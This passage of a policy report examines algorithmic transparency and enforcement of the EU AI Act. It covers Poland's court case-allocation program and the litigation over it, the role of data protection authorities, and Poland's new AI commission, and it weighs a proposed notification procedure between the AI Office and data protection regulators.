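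Disclosure therefore works best for rules that people wrote, such as the points and cut-offs in Poland's program for profiling unemployed people. For a trained model, outsiders would learn more from test results broken down by group, or from running the model themselves. Mazur accepts that transparency alone can't guarantee fair treatment. She thinks public access is compatible with inspection by specialised agencies or independent experts, and criticises those who present them as alternatives.

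### The program that assigned judges

Poland's Ministry of Justice tested a program for assigning court cases in three cities in 2017 and introduced it across the courts in 2018, according to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms. The program picked judges with a random number generator and was supposed to spread the work evenly. A ministerial regulation set the criteria. Random selection should prevent anyone from steering a case to a friendly judge, but the justice minister, a member of the government, controlled the program.

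An explanation of a single case would be of little use here, since a fair program and a rigged one could both pick the same judge. Anyone who wants to check whether the system is random needs to know how the program works and to see the results of many draws. The AI Act would probably not help either, because a random number generator is unlikely to count as AI.

The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish organisation that campaigns for open government, asked for the algorithm in 2017. It argued that the algorithm was public information and that the right to a fair trial was at stake (Digital Freedom Fund, *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland*, 2022). A Warsaw court dismissed its claim in September 2018, but the Supreme Administrative Court reversed that ruling on 19 April 2021.

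In *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*, Mazur explains the court's reasoning. The algorithm describes the steps that lead to the choice of a judge, and that description remains public information even if a computer carries out the steps. The regulation could not replace the algorithm because it set out what the program should do, not how it actually worked. But the court did not decide whether or how the ministry had to release the algorithm, and the case did not concern the source code. Mazur's deeper objection is that citizens, judges and members of parliament could not see the rules that in practice determined who heard a case. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had also found that, by the time of its audit, defects and missing functions had kept the system from allocating cases randomly and evenly.

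Mazur and Bernatt use the system to ask what would make the state's automated decisions trustworthy. They argue for procedural safeguards drawn from the rule of law and warn against treating transparency and accountability measures for automated systems separately from the wider rules that govern public authorities. They also consider who holds power over a system and whether the procedures around it support democracy and equality.

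A later case supports their point about the wider rules. In *Rowicz* (C-159/25), a Warsaw court told the EU Court of Justice that a panel of court officials had taken cases from a judge without the grounds Polish law requires. The program then drew a replacement. Publishing the source code, which the ministry still kept secret, might have shown that the draw was fair, but not why the panel took the cases from the first judge.

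Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the EU Court, gave his opinion on 19 March 2026. He considered it acceptable for a computer to allocate cases randomly if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and interference. In his view, EU law does not allow court officials to take cases away from a judge under rules that set no criteria and require no reasons. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* described the case.

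## Should data protection authorities enforce the AI Act?

Someone who complains about an AI system needs an authority that is able and willing to act, and the AI Act mostly lets each member state choose that authority. Data protection authorities have asked for this role since 2024, at least for many high-risk systems, and Mazur's recent research supports them. Most governments have divided the work among several existing regulators, while Poland has created a new one.

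### Who enforces what

Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on sale or in use. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that this authority can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the outside assessors who check some high-risk systems before sale.

For high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, Article 74(8) requires a country to choose either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions as the bodies supervising police use of personal data. Those conditions include complete independence and the authority's control over its own staff. gdpr.blog.hu's *responsible authorities for the enforcement of the ai act on national level* (2024) reproduces the article.

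| What is supervised | Who enforces the AI Act | Role of the data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI systems | Whichever market surveillance authority the country names | Depends on the country |
| High-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes | A data protection authority or an equally independent body | Enforcer, unless the country names another body |
| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services | Normally the financial supervisor | GDPR powers and Article 77 |
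| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | The same body does both jobs |
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | GDPR powers only |

Police facial recognition therefore falls under Article 74(8), but credit scoring and the profiling of unemployed people do not, so a government can exclude its data protection authority from enforcing the AI Act in those two areas.

An authority without a designation still has some powers under Article 77, which covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies. These bodies can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems in Annex III. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have it tested. These powers will be of little use until December 2027,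 when the documentation duties for those systems begin.

### The case for data protection authorities

In her article for *Privacy Laws & Business*, Mazur reports that data protection authorities are "well-suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems" and that most of them have already enforced data protection rules in cases about automated decisions. The research behind the article covered the role the AI Act allows these authorities to play, how active they have been on AI, and what role they should have.

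Data protection authorities' experience matters because a new regulator would have to learn how a credit score or a hiring test can harm someone. The Future of Privacy Forum also found that, besides Article 22, authorities were applying many other parts of the GDPR to automated decisions, including its transparency duties and its principle of fairness. But having handled such cases doesn't show that an authority handled them well, or that it can inspect a trained model, since many automated decisions involve no AI.

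Poland's profiling program suggests a further argument for Mazur's position. Whether the AI Act covers such a program depends on how it is built, but a data protection authority could investigate any version under the GDPR. If that authority also enforced the AI Act, the ministry couldn't change its main regulator by redesigning the program.

The European Data Protection Board took a similar view on 16 July 2024, when it called on governments to put data protection authorities in charge of high-risk systems (Law Society of Ireland, *Give data watchdogs key AI role*, 2024). The French authority, CNIL, explains in *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems* (2024) that they want this role because they already have experience of AI's effects on fundamental rights. The Board's members were asking for more power for themselves, so their statement is worth less than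 evidence of what they have done, which Mazur's research set out to collect.

### The case for someone else

In *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), which trains officials, sees risks in having data protection authorities enforce the AI Act. It points to their long list of duties, their lack of resources and the danger of blurring the line between the GDPR and the AI Act. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had already warned that inadequate resources threatened both the authorities' work and their independence, and that the number of complaints was a major challenge. Without more staff, an authority would have to do less for people who complain about their data if it took on AI inspections.

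Enforcing the AI Act also involves different work from enforcing the GDPR. When a bank scores loan applicants, the main questions under the GDPR are whether the bank may use their data and whether it treats them fairly. The AI Act also requires the system to be accurate, resist attack and keep proper logs. Product-safety inspectors are used to testing whether products meet requirements like these, using technical standards. For AI in lifts or medical devices, the existing product regulators are the obvious choice, and the argument that data protection authorities have experience with automated decisions hardly applies.

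The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, is already trying to combine data protection with enforcement of the AI Act. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, described the results to members of the European Parliament in March 2026. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) explained that his office is both the institutions' data protection authority and their market surveillance authority. It also assesses some of their biometric and emotion-recognition systems before use, so it may later have to inspect a system it approved.

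He set up an AI Act unit independent of the office's data protection staff and used extra money from the Parliament to recruit for it. The office also asked the institutions to complete a voluntary survey of their own AI use. Potentially high-risk uses were most common in employment and in the EU's work on security, borders and justice. The institutions, which assessed their own systems, reported no banned practices.

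This shows that one body can take on both roles if it gets the money, but the more strictly it separates the two teams, the less it gains from combining them. Wiewiórowski called for closer cooperation among data protection authorities whether or not they enforce the AI Act, but he didn't ask governments to copy the arrangement. He said that many early commentators had read the Supervisor's appointment as a hint to member states, most of which then made other choices because they saw the Act as a law about the market.

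### What governments chose

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national plans, found that 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities under the AI Act a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. It examined plans from the other 14, two of which were unofficial. Some plans gave data protection authorities a role, mainly in market surveillance, and others left them out.

By early 2026, nine countries had formally named their authorities, ten had proposals and eight had announced nothing official, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief from the European think tank interface. Of the 19 with a decision or a proposal, 17 divided market surveillance among several bodies. Germany and Hungary had two each, Sweden 11, Ireland and Latvia 13 each, and France 14. Spain's seven included its data protection authority and its central bank. The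 other two countries, Lithuania and Poland, chose a single authority, and Lithuania gave the job to its existing communications regulator.

Wiewiórowski said in March 2026 that "several" countries had given data protection authorities a formal role, but did not give a number. In most countries, such an authority would be one of many enforcers. Even with a formal role, it could have no say over a hiring system that another regulator supervises.

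### Poland's new commission

Poland's market surveillance authority is the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish). According to interface, the Ministry of Digital Affairs argued that a single expert body would cost less because AI specialists were scarce and existing regulators would compete for them. The Ministry of Finance objected to the cost. The first plan included a separate office with 100 staff and would have cost 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. The compromise cost about 278 million złoty (€65 million) and put the support staff inside the digital ministry.

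The commission now exists. President Karol Nawrocki signed the act in July 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), and most of it took effect on 11 August. People have been able to complain to the commission since 28 October, under the timetable in Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026). The Senate approved Pamela Krzypkowska as chair on 24 September. She had worked at the digital ministry and said she would be independent of it, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026). The commission has since held its first sitting, pictured on the KRiBSI website.

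Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has no seat on it. UODO had asked to be a permanent observer, which would have protected its independence, but the government left it out, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Questions surround Polish AI governance model after privacy watchdog is left out*. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, UODO also argued that the UODO president should be on Poland's list of Article 77 bodies, and cited Article 74(8) in support of its role.

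Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the text the lower house sent to the Senate, gives the commission a chair, two deputies and four other members. The competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator choose one member each. Article 77 bodies may attend without a vote. The text requires the commission to cooperate with UODO's president, specifically on AI test environments that use personal data.

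Two features of the Polish design could cause trouble. The first is that the commission may not control its own staff. As the only market surveillance authority, it would also supervise police AI, so Article 74(8) requires it to be as independent as a data protection authority, which chooses and directs its own staff. According to interface, the February 2026 draft left power over personnel with the ministry's director general, who only had to cooperate with the chair. The act requires staff to work independently when they act for the commission, but this is a weaker safeguard than letting the commission hire them. If the ministry still controls personnel, a company or citizen could plausibly argue that the commission doesn't meet the EU conditions.

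The second is the "individual opinion". For 150 złoty (about €35), a company can describe a planned AI system, give its reading of the law and ask the commission whether that reading is correct. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's reading counts as the commission's opinion. An opinion binds the commission and any public bodies it consulted, but the commission doesn't have to consult any.

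If a recruitment firm asks whether its candidate-ranking tool is exempt from the high-risk duties and the commission doesn't reply in time, the firm can rely on its own answer under the AI Act, but UODO may still find that the tool breaks the GDPR. This is legally possible because the two laws set different requirements, but the firm would reasonably feel that the state had given it conflicting answers.

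The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* calls it a gamble to expect one body to understand every sector from healthcare to policing. Poland's argument about scarce experts is still good, and a data protection authority would face the same gamble as the only enforcer. The weaker part of the Polish model is UODO's limited role, which a permanent observer's seat could have improved at almost no cost.

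### General-purpose AI and the missing notification

National choices matter much less for general-purpose models, because the AI Office enforces those rules for the whole EU. In her July 2026 article in the *Journal of Law, Market & Innovation*, Mazur asks how far the AI Act deals with the data protection problems these models raise:

- whether developers may lawfully train on personal data;
- whether they can reuse data collected for another purpose;
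- how openly they explain what they do with data;
- how people can use their rights over data that went into a model.

She uses the involvement of data protection authorities as a proxy for the Act's effect on each problem, because she reasons that they know data protection law and have the power to enforce it. She then judges the Act by whether its rules help or hinder these authorities in taking part in enforcement.

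The Act should not reduce data protection authorities' tasks or powers under the GDPR, but their part in enforcing the rules on AI systems depends largely on national governments. The AI Office is the main enforcer for general-purpose AI, and national market surveillance authorities have a limited role. Mazur finds no provision that directly ensures that data protection authorities and the AI Office tell each other when they open a case. Article 77 doesn't ensure this either, because it covers high-risk systems in Annex III rather than general-purpose models.

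The proxy works well for judging the risk that two authorities will give a model's developer conflicting orders. They may well do so if they can investigate the same model without knowing about each other, and the Act's text shows whether anything prevents that. The proxy is a weaker guide to how well people's data are protected. An authority with a formal role but no spare staff would score well and might achieve little. Authorities can also achieve a lot without a role under the Act. In March 2023, before the Act existed, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The proxy also misses rules that help without involving the authorities, such as the duty to publish a summary of training data, which authorities can read like anyone else.

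Mazur proposes a mandatory notification procedure between the AI Office and data protection authorities for cases about general-purpose models and systems. She thinks it could prevent inconsistent decisions and would encourage cooperation, especially where a country has not made its data protection authority a market surveillance authority.

Suppose a developer trains a model on posts from a health forum. The AI Office investigates whether the developer has documented its training data properly and tells it to preserve the records. Meanwhile, a data protection authority decides that the developer had no legal basis for using the posts and orders it to erase them. If the two authorities notified each other, they could agree that the developer should keep a sealed copy until both cases end. Otherwise, they might not learn of the conflict until the developer's lawyers raised it.

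Notification alone would not decide who prevails if the AI Office and a data protection authority disagreed. The AI Act gives the European Data Protection Board no power to settle the matter, since, as Wiewiórowski stressed, the Board's job is to ensure consistency under the GDPR. The rule would also need a threshold, or the AI Office could receive a notice about every complaint against a chatbot. It could cover only formal investigations of a model's provider, and the office could notify only the authority that leads cross-border GDPR cases against that company. Both sides would need permission to share confidential documents. These problems are manageable, and the proposal would cost little compared with creating or expanding a regulator.

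Until such a rule exists, Mazur expects cooperation to depend heavily on the principle of sincere cooperation. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU and its member states to help each other carry out tasks under EU law. The EU Court of Justice showed what this can mean in practice in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had relied on breaches of the GDPR in finding that Facebook's owner had abused its market power. The Court allowed a competition authority to consider the GDPR in such a case, on these conditions:

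1. It must check whether a data protection authority or court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and it may not depart from that ruling.
2. If it has doubts, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and, where appropriate, wait for its decision.
3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the competition authority may continue.

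The same reasoning could apply to the AI Office, but it would give less protection than Mazur's rule. The competition authority had to consult because its own case required interpreting the GDPR. The AI Office can often decide whether a developer has documented a model properly without interpreting the GDPR, so it may see no reason to consult a data protection authority. The ruling also sets no fixed deadline or form for a notice, and the Court would probably learn of a failure to cooperate only after a company had challenged one of the decisions.

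The need for notification grows with the AI Office's powers, because any system that moves to the office would no longer be supervised by the national authorities that a data protection authority can most easily reach. The 2024 text already allowed the office to supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. Marcelin explains that the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus sought to centralise supervision of those systems further and to add AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Data protection authorities cautiously supported the proposal but warned about accountability and fundamental rights, according to MLex's *EU data watchdogs back AI Act simplification but warn against weakening safeguards*. The legislators changed parts of the proposal before adopting it, including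 its timetable, so the office's present powers may differ from those proposed.
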